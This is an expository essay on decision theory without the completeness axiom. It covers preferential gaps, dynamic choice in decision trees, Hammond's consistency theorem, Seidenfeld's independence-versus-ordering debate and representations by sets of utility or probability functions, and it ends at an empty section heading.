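# Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom

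## What completeness requires and how choices over time are described

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard form, expected utility theory, derives from a few axioms about preference the rule that an agent should rank uncertain options by their probability-weighted average on a single numerical scale. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that studies sequences of decisions, where earlier choices determine which options remain. Without completeness, an agent may have no ranking of some pairs of options, which raises the question of whether it can still choose coherently over a series of decisions.

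Missing rankings of this kind are easy to find. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a woman called Kay compares a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. For her, neither is better than the other. A seven-day holiday would be slightly better than the six-day one, but still not better than the course. The six-day holiday and the course are therefore not equally good for her, because if they were, the extra day should have made the holiday better than the course.

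### Telling a gap from indifference

Write X ≿ Y when the agent weakly prefers X to Y, meaning that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the standard axioms, defines three further relations from this one:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold.
- Preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds.

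Completeness means that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X for every X and Y, so a single pair for which neither holds violates it. Expected utility theory requires completeness because it represents preference by one function u, with X ≿ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. These expected values are real numbers, and one of any two real numbers is at least as high as the other, so X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X must hold.

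In a single choice, a gap looks the same as indifference, because either way the agent has no strict preference and may take either option. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference as a gap would not make an agent who satisfies expected utility theory any easier to exploit. The distinction gets its practical content from how the agent responds to small changes in the options. A sweetening of an option A, written A+, is the same option made slightly better in some respect the agent cares about; a souring, A−, is slightly worse. If the agent is indifferent between two options, any sweetening or souring of one creates a strict preference, whereas a gap remains after at least some of these changes. Gustafsson stipulates this as part of what "gap" means. He adds the substantive assumption that if a gap remains after some souring of one option, it also remains after some souring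 of the other, because whatever makes the two options hard to compare should work in both directions.

The small-improvement test applies this to Kay, who strictly prefers the seven-day holiday to the six-day one. If strict preference carries over indifference, then X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z together give X ≻ Z. So if Kay were indifferent between the six-day holiday and the course, she would strictly prefer the seven-day holiday to the course. She does not, so she is not indifferent. She also has no strict preference between the six-day holiday and the course, so she has a gap between them.

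*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2024) proves that the test is valid if and only if the carrying-over condition holds among the three options concerned. (The version of the test that uses a small worsening needs the mirror-image condition, that X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z give X ≻ Z.) The condition fails in one of Gustafsson's examples, where a coffee drinker cares only about taste. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. The drinker is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and improving the one-lump cup to three lumps still does not make it better than the two-lump cup. The test would indicate a gap, although the drinker has ranked every pair.

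The pattern in Kay's case shows that some part of the standard picture fails, but not exactly which part. van Hees and colleagues also give a weaker result that is useful for diagnosing real agents. Suppose the agent's weak preferences never form a cycle containing a strict preference. (The coffee drinker's do: one lump is at least as good as two, two at least as good as three, and three strictly better than one.) Then the pattern guarantees a gap somewhere among the three options, though it may be between the course and the longer holiday rather than the course and the shorter one.

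Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test cannot tell true incomparability from indeterminacy, or vagueness, in the words "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". Perhaps it is simply unsettled whether seven days at the beach are better for Kay than the course. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds instead that such options do stand in a positive relation, being "on a par". Whether options like Kay's are incomparable or on a par makes little difference to choice over time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the question aside because the same trouble arises either way. Vagueness is harder to set aside, at least for someone who wants to write the preferences down, because an unsettled ranking is not the same as a definite absence of ranking.

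An agent has a gap when it compares two options and neither comes out at least as high as the other. A pair it has not yet compared need not be a gap, because Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but computes each sum on request. On this reading, completeness requires only a procedure that always returns a ranking. This answers the objection that no finite mind could rank everything, but not the doubt, which the economist Robert Aumann raised in the 1960s, about whether the procedure must always return a ranking. In practice the distinction between gaps and unmade comparisons is less clear, since working out a common measure for two very different options may take more effort than it is worth, and people then treat the options as unranked.

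### A numerical example

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, one popular way to represent incomplete preferences is to replace the single utility function with a set of them. Each function represents one possible way to complete the agent's ranking.

| Option | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| A− | 9 | 4 |
| A−− | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
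| B− | 4 | 9 |

The agent prefers one option to another when both of its scores are higher, and has a gap when one score is higher and the other lower. No two of these options tie on a score, so the example needs no rule for ties. A can stand for Kay's seven-day holiday, A− for the six-day holiday, A−− for a five-day one, B for the painting course and B− for a slightly worse course. The first function then gives more weight to time with the children, and the second gives more to painting.

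A scores higher than A− on both scales (10 to 9 and 5 to 4), so A ≻ A−. A scores higher than B on the first scale (10 to 5) but lower on the second (5 to 10), so there is a gap between them, written A ∥ B. The gap remains when A is soured to A−, which scores 9 to B's 5 and 4 to B's 10, so A− ∥ B. A−− also has a gap with B, and all three versions of A have a gap with B−. Within each family the order is strict, with A ≻ A− ≻ A−− and B ≻ B−.

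If both of A's scores fall by the same amount, the gap with B remains as long as that amount is under five points. If they fall by six, A becomes (4, −1), which B beats on both scores. A gap can therefore be insensitive to small changes and still be replaced by a clear preference when the changes are large.

Suppose another agent ranks the same options by the plain average of the two scores. A and B both average 7.5, so this agent is indifferent between them. A− averages 6.5, so the agent prefers B to A−. The agent with the gap also has no preference between A and B, but it has none between A− and B either.

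### Trees, plans and three ways of choosing

A decision tree sets out the choices, chance events and final outcomes in the order the agent meets them. A choice node, usually drawn as a square, is a point where the agent picks which branch to follow. That branch may end in an outcome or lead to further nodes.

A chance node, usually drawn as a circle, is a point where an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. If a fair coin leads to A on heads and to B on tails, the expected scores at that node are (7.5, 7.5), so there is a gap between this gamble and each of A and B.

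A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent might reach while following it. The plan's prospect is the probability distribution over final outcomes that results from following it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome with only two choice nodes. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. At the first node, Abraham either refuses to go or sets out. At the second, at the foot of the mountain, he either turns back or sacrifices Isaac. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to weigh against each other. But turning back at the mountain is definitely worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Refusing at home therefore corresponds to A, turning back to A−, and the sacrifice to B.

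Decision theorists distinguish three ways of choosing through such a tree. At each node, a naive agent looks at the prospects of all the plans still available and takes the first step of one it finds acceptable. It does not consider whether it will later abandon that plan.

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the last nodes, then works backwards, treating each earlier option as leading to wherever the predicted choices lead.

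A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at nodes where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

A naive Abraham may set out aiming for B, since he does not prefer refusing to B. At the mountain he plans afresh and may turn back, because he has a preferential gap between turning back and going on. A sophisticated Abraham tries to predict his choice at the mountain but cannot, because the gap leaves both options open. If a resolute Abraham sets out with a plan to obey, he carries it out, so he never ends up with A−.

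In trees of this kind, the agent knows the whole tree in advance and its preferences do not change along the way. This separates the problem of preference gaps from better-known problems with choice over time. Someone who means to save for retirement but prefers to spend as each payday approaches has preferences that reverse over time. Someone who prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A has stable but cyclic preferences. Abraham's preferences neither reverse nor form a cycle, but he can still end up with an outcome he ranks below another he could have had.

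### Four meanings of "coherent"

A plan is dominated when the agent strictly prefers the prospect of some other plan that was available at the start. Setting out and then turning back is a dominated plan for Abraham, because he prefers refusing at home. With this term in hand, one can separate four conditions that writers may have in mind when they call a series of choices coherent:

1. The agent's preferences never force it to follow a dominated plan.
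2. The agent's preferences never permit it to follow a dominated plan.
3. The agent's later choices agree with the plans it adopted earlier.
4. What the agent may rationally choose at a node depends only on what can still happen from there. This condition has the name separability.

Whether an agent with gaps in their preferences can be coherent depends on which condition coherence is taken to require. Suppose Abraham may choose any maximal option, meaning one to which he strictly prefers no other available option. His preferences don't force him into the dominated plan, since he can stay at home or go through with the sacrifice. They do permit it, because each of its two steps is acceptable when he takes it. If he sets out intending to obey and then turns back, he departs from his plan. He still satisfies separability, since at the mountain he considers only what is still ahead of him. The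 agent who ranks options by average score meets all four conditions in this tree, because at the mountain that agent chooses B over A− whatever happened earlier.

Gustafsson distinguishes the first two conditions with the terms forcing and non-forcing. A money pump is a series of offers that ends with the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. It is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and non-forcing if rationality never prohibits going along but at some step does not require it. "Permit" in the second condition means only "do not prohibit", because Gustafsson holds that an option on one side of a gap is neither rationally permitted nor irrational. He also treats paying for what one could have kept as a worse sign than following a dominated plan, because every plan can be dominated in an endless series of trades, even for an agent with ordinary,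 complete preferences. In his example, each trade adds a little money, but accepting all of them brings a loss. The agent does better to stop than to go on for ever, but wherever it stops, stopping one trade later would have paid more. The first condition is therefore a fair demand only in finite trees.

Two obvious rules would make Abraham meet the second condition. The first forbids him to turn back once he has set out. It violates separability, because someone who faced the same two options at the mountain with no earlier chance to refuse could choose either. The second forbids him to set out at all, because setting out might end in A− and cannot end in anything he prefers to A. It satisfies separability but rules out B, which he never ranked below A. Gustafsson defends the second rule for trees of this shape, then uses the same caution to build a longer series of offers in which an agent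 with preferential gaps must take the loss.

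## Deciding whether to require completeness: Hammond's consistency argument

Both rules that keep Abraham out of the dominated plan make him give up something, either separability or the option of B. The economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved a theorem implying that an agent must make this kind of sacrifice unless its choices fit a complete ranking. Instead of starting from preferences, he places conditions on what an agent does in decision trees and derives the ranking from them.

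### Three conditions on behaviour

Hammond's agent has a rule that lists, for each choice node, the moves it may make there. The list can contain more than one move. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, puts three conditions on the rule:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every logically possible finite tree, and at every choice node it lists at least one move.
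2. **Consistency in subtrees.** This is Hammond's form of separability: the rule lists the same moves in the part of a tree that starts at a given node, whether that part stands alone or belongs to something larger.
3. **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same outcomes feasible, the agent may end up with the same outcomes in both, however different the trees look.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, retells an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that illustrates the third condition. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already had the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio. The possible outcomes are the same whether he orders everything at once or buys the car first and then decides on the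 radio, so taking the radio in one case but not the other violates consequentialism.

Hammond calls the second condition "almost tautological". An agent that has reached a node faces only the rest of the tree, so earlier recommendations about that node no longer have any force. The condition does not require the agent to keep to its plans, as Lotito shows in a review of the field, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The review discusses a potential addict, an example Hammond first used in 1976. He would most like to try a drug and stop in time, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become addicted, but once he has started he will prefer to go on. If he is naive, he starts and becomes addicted. If he is sophisticated, he foresees the change in his preferences and never starts. Either way he satisfies subtree consistency, because at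 each node he does what he would do if the tree began there. He also violates consequentialism either way, since he would try the drug and stop in time if he could settle the matter with a single choice at the start. So the second condition excludes very little without the third.

### The contraction step

Under consequentialism, the outcomes the agent may end up with depend only on which outcomes are feasible. Write F for a feasible set and C(F) for the outcomes in it that the agent may end up with. The step that carries most of the argument is a contraction condition:

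> If G is a subset of F, and at least one member of C(F) lies in G, then C(G) = C(F) ∩ G.

If a menu F is reduced to a smaller menu G that still contains at least one option acceptable in F, then the options acceptable in G are exactly those acceptable in F that remain. The derivation uses a tree whose first node offers each outcome in F that lies outside G, plus a branch to a second node, where the agent picks from G.

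1. The whole tree makes F feasible, so the agent may end up with any member of C(F) and nothing else.
2. The second node, standing alone, makes G feasible and so leads to C(G). By subtree consistency, it leads to C(G) in the larger tree as well.
3. Some member of C(F) lies in G. The agent can reach it only through the second node, so the rule must list the move to that node.
4. Among the outcomes in G, the agent may therefore end up with exactly those in C(G). By line 1 these are also the members of C(F) that lie in G, so the two sets are the same.

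### From choices to a ranking

Now write X R Y when the agent may choose X from the pair {X, Y}. The rule always lists at least one move, so X R Y or Y R X holds for every pair, and R is complete. Hammond gets the rest in a few steps, each of which follows from the contraction condition with {X, Y} as the smaller set:

- If X is in C(F), then X R Y for every Y in F, because C({X, Y}) must still contain X.
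- If X is in C(F) and Y R X, then Y is in C(F) too, because C({X, Y}) contains only members of C(F).
- If X R Y and Y R Z, then X R Z. To see this, consider {X, Y, Z}, from which the agent may choose something. If it may choose Z, it may also choose Y, by the previous line. If it may choose Y, it may also choose X. So it may choose X in every case, and the first line gives X R Z.

R is therefore transitive as well as complete, and the agent always ends up with an outcome that R ranks at the top of the feasible set.

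Chance nodes add independence, the condition that a preference between two options survives when both are mixed with the same third option. Suppose a chance node leads with probability α to a choice between X and Y, and otherwise to Z. At the start, the agent can plan for an α chance of X or an α chance of Y, with Z otherwise in both cases. If the agent reaches the choice, it does what it would do if X and Y were the only options. So it may choose the mixture with X exactly when it may choose X over Y. Lotito describes this as deciding before a coin lands what to take if it lands heads, when tails gives the same thing regardless. α must be positive, because Hammond notes in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that if the trees included zero-probability branches, the conditions would force the agent to be indifferent between everything.

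Conversely, any complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence produces behaviour that meets the three conditions. But these conditions don't guarantee that an agent maximises expected utility. An agent might first minimise the chance of the worst outcome, and consider the chance of the best one only to break ties. Its ranking is complete and satisfies independence, but no single utility function represents it. Hammond excludes such agents by adding a continuity condition, which prevents acceptable choices from changing abruptly when probabilities change slightly.

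### Where a preferential gap breaks the step

Suppose again that Abraham may choose any maximal option among A (staying at home), A− (turning back) and B (the sacrifice). From {A, A−, B} he may choose A or B, since only A− is worse than another option in the set. From {A−, B} he may choose either. But B was acceptable in the larger set and remains available in the smaller one, so the contraction condition allows him only B.

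Choosing maximal options satisfies only half of the condition. Removing options cannot make a maximal option worse than any that remain, so B stays acceptable when A is removed. But the condition also requires that no new option become acceptable while B is still available, and A− becomes acceptable once A is gone.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, study these halves for almost any way of choosing, without assuming probabilities or utilities. If the acceptable plans for a tree must match the acceptable plans for each subtree exactly, a complete and transitive ranking is still necessary. Backward induction can work under the weaker requirement that every acceptable plan continues acceptably in every subtree. Abraham meets this requirement if he judges whole plans at the outset. He then has two acceptable plans,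 staying at home and going through with the sacrifice, and the second continues acceptably at the mountain. Turning back is also acceptable there, but no acceptable plan includes it.

Which of Hammond's conditions Abraham violates depends on what he does about this:

- If he may set out and then turn back, he may end up with A−. He could not end up with A− if he faced all three options at once, so he violates consequentialism.
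- If he must go through with the sacrifice once he has set out, he violates subtree consistency. This is the resolute answer, which the philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina defend in different forms.
- If he must stay at home, he may end up only with A. To satisfy consequentialism, he must then also insist on A when he faces all three options at once, and the contraction condition makes him choose A from {A, B}. But suppose another tree offers B at once, or a later choice between A and B−. The same caution makes him insist on B there, and so choose B from {A, B}. He cannot do both.

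### Does the theorem prove completeness or assume it?

Completeness enters Hammond's argument before he considers any tree with more than one choice. He notes that his preference relation is complete by definition, because he counts an agent as indifferent between two options if it may choose either. Abraham may choose either A or B, so this definition counts him as indifferent between them, although he has a preferential gap.

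The longer trees add transitivity. For Abraham, A− R B and B R A both hold, but A− R A does not, because he would never take A− when A is the alternative. His R is complete but intransitive. This is the pattern from the small-improvement test, expressed in terms of choice. The theorem therefore excludes the typical behaviour of an agent with preference gaps, but for violating transitivity rather than completeness. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness starts from preferences that include gaps, so it does not depend on Hammond's definition.

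Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) began a forum discussion of the theorem. Anthony DiGiovanni objected there that the theorem shows only that a complete ranking can represent an agent's behaviour, and that whether the agent should have complete preferences when it compares its options is a separate question. Grilo agreed, and quoted an answer from the AI model Claude, according to which an agent that finds two options incomparable and picks arbitrarily behaves exactly like an indifferent one. That is true of a single pair but not of A, A− and B, where picking arbitrarily violates the contraction condition and indifference does not.

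DiGiovanni's objection still has force, because an agent can have preference gaps and choose by a fixed rule that ignores them. Suppose it always takes the option with the higher average of the two scores from the earlier table. Its choices then meet all of Hammond's conditions, even though it may still judge that neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. For someone building a decision-maker, the theorem therefore constrains the rule that selects actions but does not settle how the system should represent what it values.

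The requirement that the rule always list a move is also safe only if "may choose" means "is not prohibited from choosing". Hammond defends the requirement by quoting the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that one cannot abstain from a decision; if doing nothing is possible, it is one of the options. But Gustafsson counts neither side of a gap as rationally permitted, so a rule that listed only permitted moves would list nothing when A and B are the only options.

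Critics such as Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams have objected to judging acts by their outcomes alone. Hammond replies that anything relevant to a decision can be included in the description of the outcome, and he accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology. His reply gives defenders of incomplete preferences another way to resist his argument. Turning back after passing up the chance to stay at home could be a different outcome from turning back without having had that chance. Abraham's two-step tree and the single choice among three options would then have different feasible sets, so he would not have to treat them alike.

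This reply makes the unrestricted domain harder to defend. The proof requires trees in which any outcome can appear anywhere, including a tree where Abraham turns back "after passing up the chance to stay" although no node offered him that chance. Hammond accepts purely hypothetical trees, but this one is self-contradictory. The argument seems to me strongest when outcomes are things like money or goods, whose descriptions don't mention how the agent got them.

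### Giving up independence or giving up the ordering

The theorem derives both an ordering (a complete and transitive ranking) and independence. Someone who rejects the conclusion could give up either. Teddy Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (2008), first published in 1988, compares the two options. Most critics of expected utility give up independence, but Hammond lists Seidenfeld, Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley as the notable exceptions, who give up the ordering.

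The usual reason for giving up independence is a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. As Lotito sets them out, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both pairs, the options differ only in what happens with a probability of 11%, where one gives $1 million for certain and the other gives a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% gives $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this common part should make no difference to the choice.

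Such preferences can lead to inconsistency in a decision tree. Suppose a person has an 11% chance of reaching a choice between the sure million and the 10-in-11 chance of five million, and otherwise gets nothing. Beforehand, they plan to take the gamble, but if they prefer the sure million whenever it is directly on offer, they will abandon the plan when they reach the choice. A sophisticated person foresees this and considers only plans that they will carry out. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article on Seidenfeld's criticism, points out that someone who violates independence can avoid inconsistency in this way.

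Seidenfeld argues that sophistication is not enough. His argument rests on dynamic substitution, the principle that if an agent is indifferent between two options at a later node, replacing one with the other should not change whether an earlier plan that leads there is acceptable.

The principle fails, for example, for an agent who values any gamble at the midpoint between its average prize and its worst prize. The agent's ranking is complete and transitive, since every gamble gets a number, but it violates independence.

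| Prospect | Average | Worst | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 for certain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Even chance of $12 or $4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Coin toss: heads nothing, tails the sure $6 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss: heads nothing, tails the even chance | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The agent is indifferent between the sure $6 and the even chance of $12 or $4. Suppose it chooses at the start between $1.75 and the coin toss. It takes the toss if tails leads to the even chance, but takes the $1.75 if tails leads to the sure $6. Replacing the even chance with the sure $6, which the agent likes exactly as much, therefore changes the plan of tossing the coin from acceptable to unacceptable.

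An agent that gives up the ordering and keeps independence can pass this test. The agent with two scores is indifferent between two options only if they tie on both, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the expected scores of any earlier plan. Its gaps also remain when both options are mixed with a third. If a fair coin gives A−− on tails and either A or B on heads, the expected scores are (9, 4) with A and (6.5, 6.5) with B, so the gap remains. Seidenfeld concludes that giving up independence leads to incoherence over a sequence of choices, and that it is better to give up the ordering.

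The asymmetry depends on applying the principle only to indifference. Suppose Abraham can get only B at the mountain. Setting out is then acceptable, because he has a gap between A and B. If we replace B with A−, setting out becomes unacceptable, because he prefers A to A−. Yet he had no preference between B and A− either, so if the principle covered all pairs without a strict preference, Abraham would violate it just as the midpoint agent does. There is a good reason to exclude gaps, since an agent with a gap does not regard the options as equally good and so has no ground for treating them as interchangeable. But this reason depends on what the agent judges, so anyone who follows Hammond in reading preference off choice cannot use it.

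### The dispute over substitution

McClennen objected that dynamic substitution begs the question. People who reject independence already think that an option's value can depend on what would have happened otherwise, so they have no reason to expect that exchanging two options at a later node will leave the earlier plan as good as it was. Seidenfeld answered with a separate proof of the principle. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, traces the exchange from 1988 onwards and argues that the proof is invalid.

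Seidenfeld replied by asking whether the agent's indifference can remain stable. Suppose that tails in the coin toss leads to a choice between the sure $6 and the even chance. The midpoint agent is indifferent at that choice, so it may take either. At the start, though, it strictly prefers to take the even chance on tails, by 2 to 1.5. The same tree therefore permits both plans, even though the agent strictly prefers one of them at the start.

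A defender might let the agent break the tie in favour of the even chance, since that was the better plan at the start. Raising the sure $6 to $6.20 tests whether this is really a tie. If the agent was only breaking a tie, it now takes the $6.20, and the value of the coin toss at the start falls from 2 to 1.55. If it stays with the even chance, it was not indifferent at the node, so its preferences there differ from those it had when it considered the two options by themselves. Seidenfeld concluded that preferences of this kind cannot preserve the indifference at every node.

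I think this shows a real drawback of giving up independence. It is a weaker argument for giving up the ordering instead, because Abraham's preferences also permit a plan that he disprefers from the start. If coherence means never permitting a dominated plan, giving up either one leaves the agent incoherent unless the agent adds a further rule for choosing. If coherence means only that options the agent is indifferent between are interchangeable, an agent with gaps in its preferences can be coherent, but the midpoint agent cannot.

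An agent that satisfies all three of Hammond's conditions must choose as if it had a complete ranking, so a designer who wants the agent's choices to reflect gaps in its preferences has to decide which condition to give up.

| Premise | What it contributes | Who rejects or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every finite tree | Allows the tree behind the contraction step | Anyone who writes past opportunities into outcomes |
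| The rule always lists a move | Makes R complete | Anyone who lists only rationally permitted moves and accepts Gustafsson's account of gaps |
| Only feasible outcomes matter | Makes choice depend on F alone | Sen and Williams, in ethics |
| Behaviour in a subtree is the same as if it stood alone | With the previous premise, gives contraction and transitivity | McClennen and Machina |
| "May choose either" counts as indifference | Turns choices into preferences | DiGiovanni, as an account of deliberation |
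| Trees include chance nodes with positive probabilities | With the conditions on behaviour, gives independence | Defenders of Allais's choices reject the result |
| Acceptable choices do not jump as probabilities change | Gives a utility function | Anyone who gives one aim absolute priority |
| Indifferent options are interchangeable at later nodes (Seidenfeld's premise) | Counts against giving up independence | McClennen; Rabinowicz disputes the proof |

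## Representing incomplete preferences and choosing once

A designer who wants an agent to have preferential gaps needs a way to represent them. The table of scores for Kay's holidays and painting courses does this with two utility functions. The general form is a unanimity ranking over a set of utility functions, in which the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function gives X at least as high an expected value as Y. This rule also covers ties on a single score, which did not arise in the table. For example, the agent strictly prefers an option that scores (10, 6) to A, which scores (10, 5), because the option is no worse on either score and better on one.

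A designer can use several theorems to determine which axioms an agent satisfies when its preferences are given by the unanimity ranking.

### Sets of utility functions

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had derived expected utility from axioms in the 1940s. He dropped completeness but kept transitivity and independence. Independence here works in both directions: mixing two options with the same third option neither removes a preference between them nor creates one. He also kept two other conditions:

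- **Reflexivity.** The agent weakly prefers every option to itself.
- **Continuity.** If the agent strictly prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z, however little of X the mixture contains, then it does not strictly prefer Z to Y.

When there are finitely many basic outcomes, these conditions guarantee at least one utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y if X ≻ Y, and the same expected utility if X ∼ Y. The converse need not hold. For Kay, the plain average of the two scores is such a function, but it also puts B above A−, where she has a gap. Someone who knows only the averages cannot tell which of the rankings they give are her preferences. In a correction also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the original article's further theorems and showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences,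 or if the continuity condition is stronger.

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a result that works in both directions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes and extends it. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy reflexivity, transitivity, independence and a continuity condition if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

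> X ≿ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U.

Continuity is now a stronger requirement. If the agent weakly prefers each lottery in a converging sequence to the matching lottery in another, it must also weakly prefer the first sequence's limit to the second's. This excludes an agent that ranks options by time with the children and uses painting only to break ties. Such an agent prefers options scoring (0.1, 0), (0.01, 0), (0.001, 0) and so on to one scoring (0, 1), but it does not weakly prefer their limit, (0, 0), to (0, 1).

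The original theorem covers, for example, all lotteries over sums of money between two fixed limits. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it also holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti proved that it does when the outcomes can be put in a list, even an infinite one, and that it fails for larger sets. This failure does not affect a system with a finite list of outcomes.

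Without completeness, a set of utility functions replaces the single one, but the rest of expected utility theory still holds. The functions may belong to an agent unsure of its future tastes, to the members of a group, or to a car buyer who cares about price, safety and style.

Different sets U can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a function in U by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes no comparison between options. Adding a weighted average of functions already in U also changes none, because an option that scores at least as high as another on each of those functions also scores at least as high on their average. Kay's two scores therefore represent the same preferences as the set of all their weighted averages. However, some rules for choosing give different answers depending on which of these sets they use.

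### Sets of probabilities

Truman Bewley's model, from 1986, locates the incompleteness in beliefs. An act gives a prize in each possible state of the world. The agent has one utility function u but a set P of probability distributions over the states, and

> f ≿ g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g under every p in P.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, set out the axioms in a form that makes the comparison with the standard theory easy. Bewley's agent satisfies transitivity, independence and continuity, and weakly prefers any act that is at least as good in every state. Completeness still applies to acts whose prize is the same in every state, so the agent knows what it likes and lacks only a single estimate of how likely things are. (Bewley adds an assumption about staying with the status quo, which belongs with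 models of actual behaviour.)

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, illustrates the model with an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, and the agent values money linearly. If the probability of black is p, the bet's expected value is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. An agent whose set P gives black probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 has a preference gap between betting and not betting. If evidence narrows that range to between 0.45 and 0.7, the agent prefers to bet.

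Replacing "every" with "at least one" would make the agent weakly prefer f to g when some probability in the set supports this. Nakamura and Yanagita describe the resulting preferences, which the economists Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied, as complete but intransitive. Hammond's definition of preference produced the same pattern for Abraham.

### Pairs of probabilities and utilities

An agent may be unsure of its beliefs and its values. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, starts from the same framework of states and prizes and assumes transitivity, reflexivity, independence and continuity. He adds a best and a worst prize, with the best strictly preferred to the worst, so all utilities can lie between 0 and 1.

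These axioms hold if and only if the preferences can be represented by unanimity over some closed, convex set of functions v(s, c). Each v(s, c) gives the expected utility of receiving prize c in state s. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The functions do not separate belief from value, because a prize may be worth more in one state than in another. A probability and utility pair is the special case v(s, c) = p(s)u(c), where the prize has the same utility in every state.

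The standard way to get such pairs is to assume an axiom of state-independence. Suppose an agent prefers one prize to another if it rains, and assigns rain a probability definitely above zero. The axiom then requires the same preference if it stays dry. When preferences are complete, the axiom is enough to give one probability distribution and one utility function. Nau shows that without completeness it guarantees only that the representing set contains at least one pair. He needs a stronger version of the axiom to get a representation by pairs alone.

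Suppose the agent considers two pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. In the first pair, rain has a probability of 0.2 and a middling prize has a utility of 0.2. In the second, both numbers are 0.8.

| Function | Probability of rain | v(rain, prize) | v(dry, prize) | Utility of prize in rain | Utility of prize when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
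| Pair 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Whenever both pairs rank one act above another, their average does too. But under the average, the prize is worth more than twice as much in the rain than otherwise, which is not true under either pair. A designer can store the two pairs without the average, but no one could tell from the preferences alone that it was left out.

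A simpler method is to collect a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities, then pair every probability with every utility. Nau says this arises naturally when people assess the two independently, but lacks a compelling basis in axioms. The method also discards any connection between particular beliefs and particular values. If one expert holds the first pair and another the second, the combined set includes a probability of 0.2 with a utility of 0.8, which neither expert holds.

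### Why unanimity obeys independence

All the unanimity rankings above satisfy independence for the same reason. If α is the probability of getting X or Y in a mixture with a third option Z, mixing multiplies the difference between their expected values by α:

> E[u(αX + (1−α)Z)] − E[u(αY + (1−α)Z)] = α(E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]).

Since α is positive, mixing does not change the sign of the difference in expected utility for any function in the set. The functions therefore agree on the ranking after mixing exactly when they agreed before, so any preference gap remains.

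Hill doubts that gaps always behave this way. Suppose that nine of fifteen balls drawn from the urn were black. That may be enough evidence to accept the bet that pays $15 or loses $10, but not one that pays $1.5 million or loses $1 million. Independence requires the agent to treat the two bets alike, because if utility is linear in money, the small bet is equivalent to a 1-in-100,000 chance of the large one. Transitivity also commits the agent to the million-dollar bet if it accepts every step in a series that raises the possible gain by $15 and the possible loss by $10.

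Hill lets the set of probabilities grow with the stakes, so that important decisions require beliefs the agent holds with more confidence. Independence and transitivity then apply only when the agent has a definite preference between the options. This gives designers a reason to check whether one fixed set of probabilities suits both trivial and serious decisions.

### Rules for a single choice

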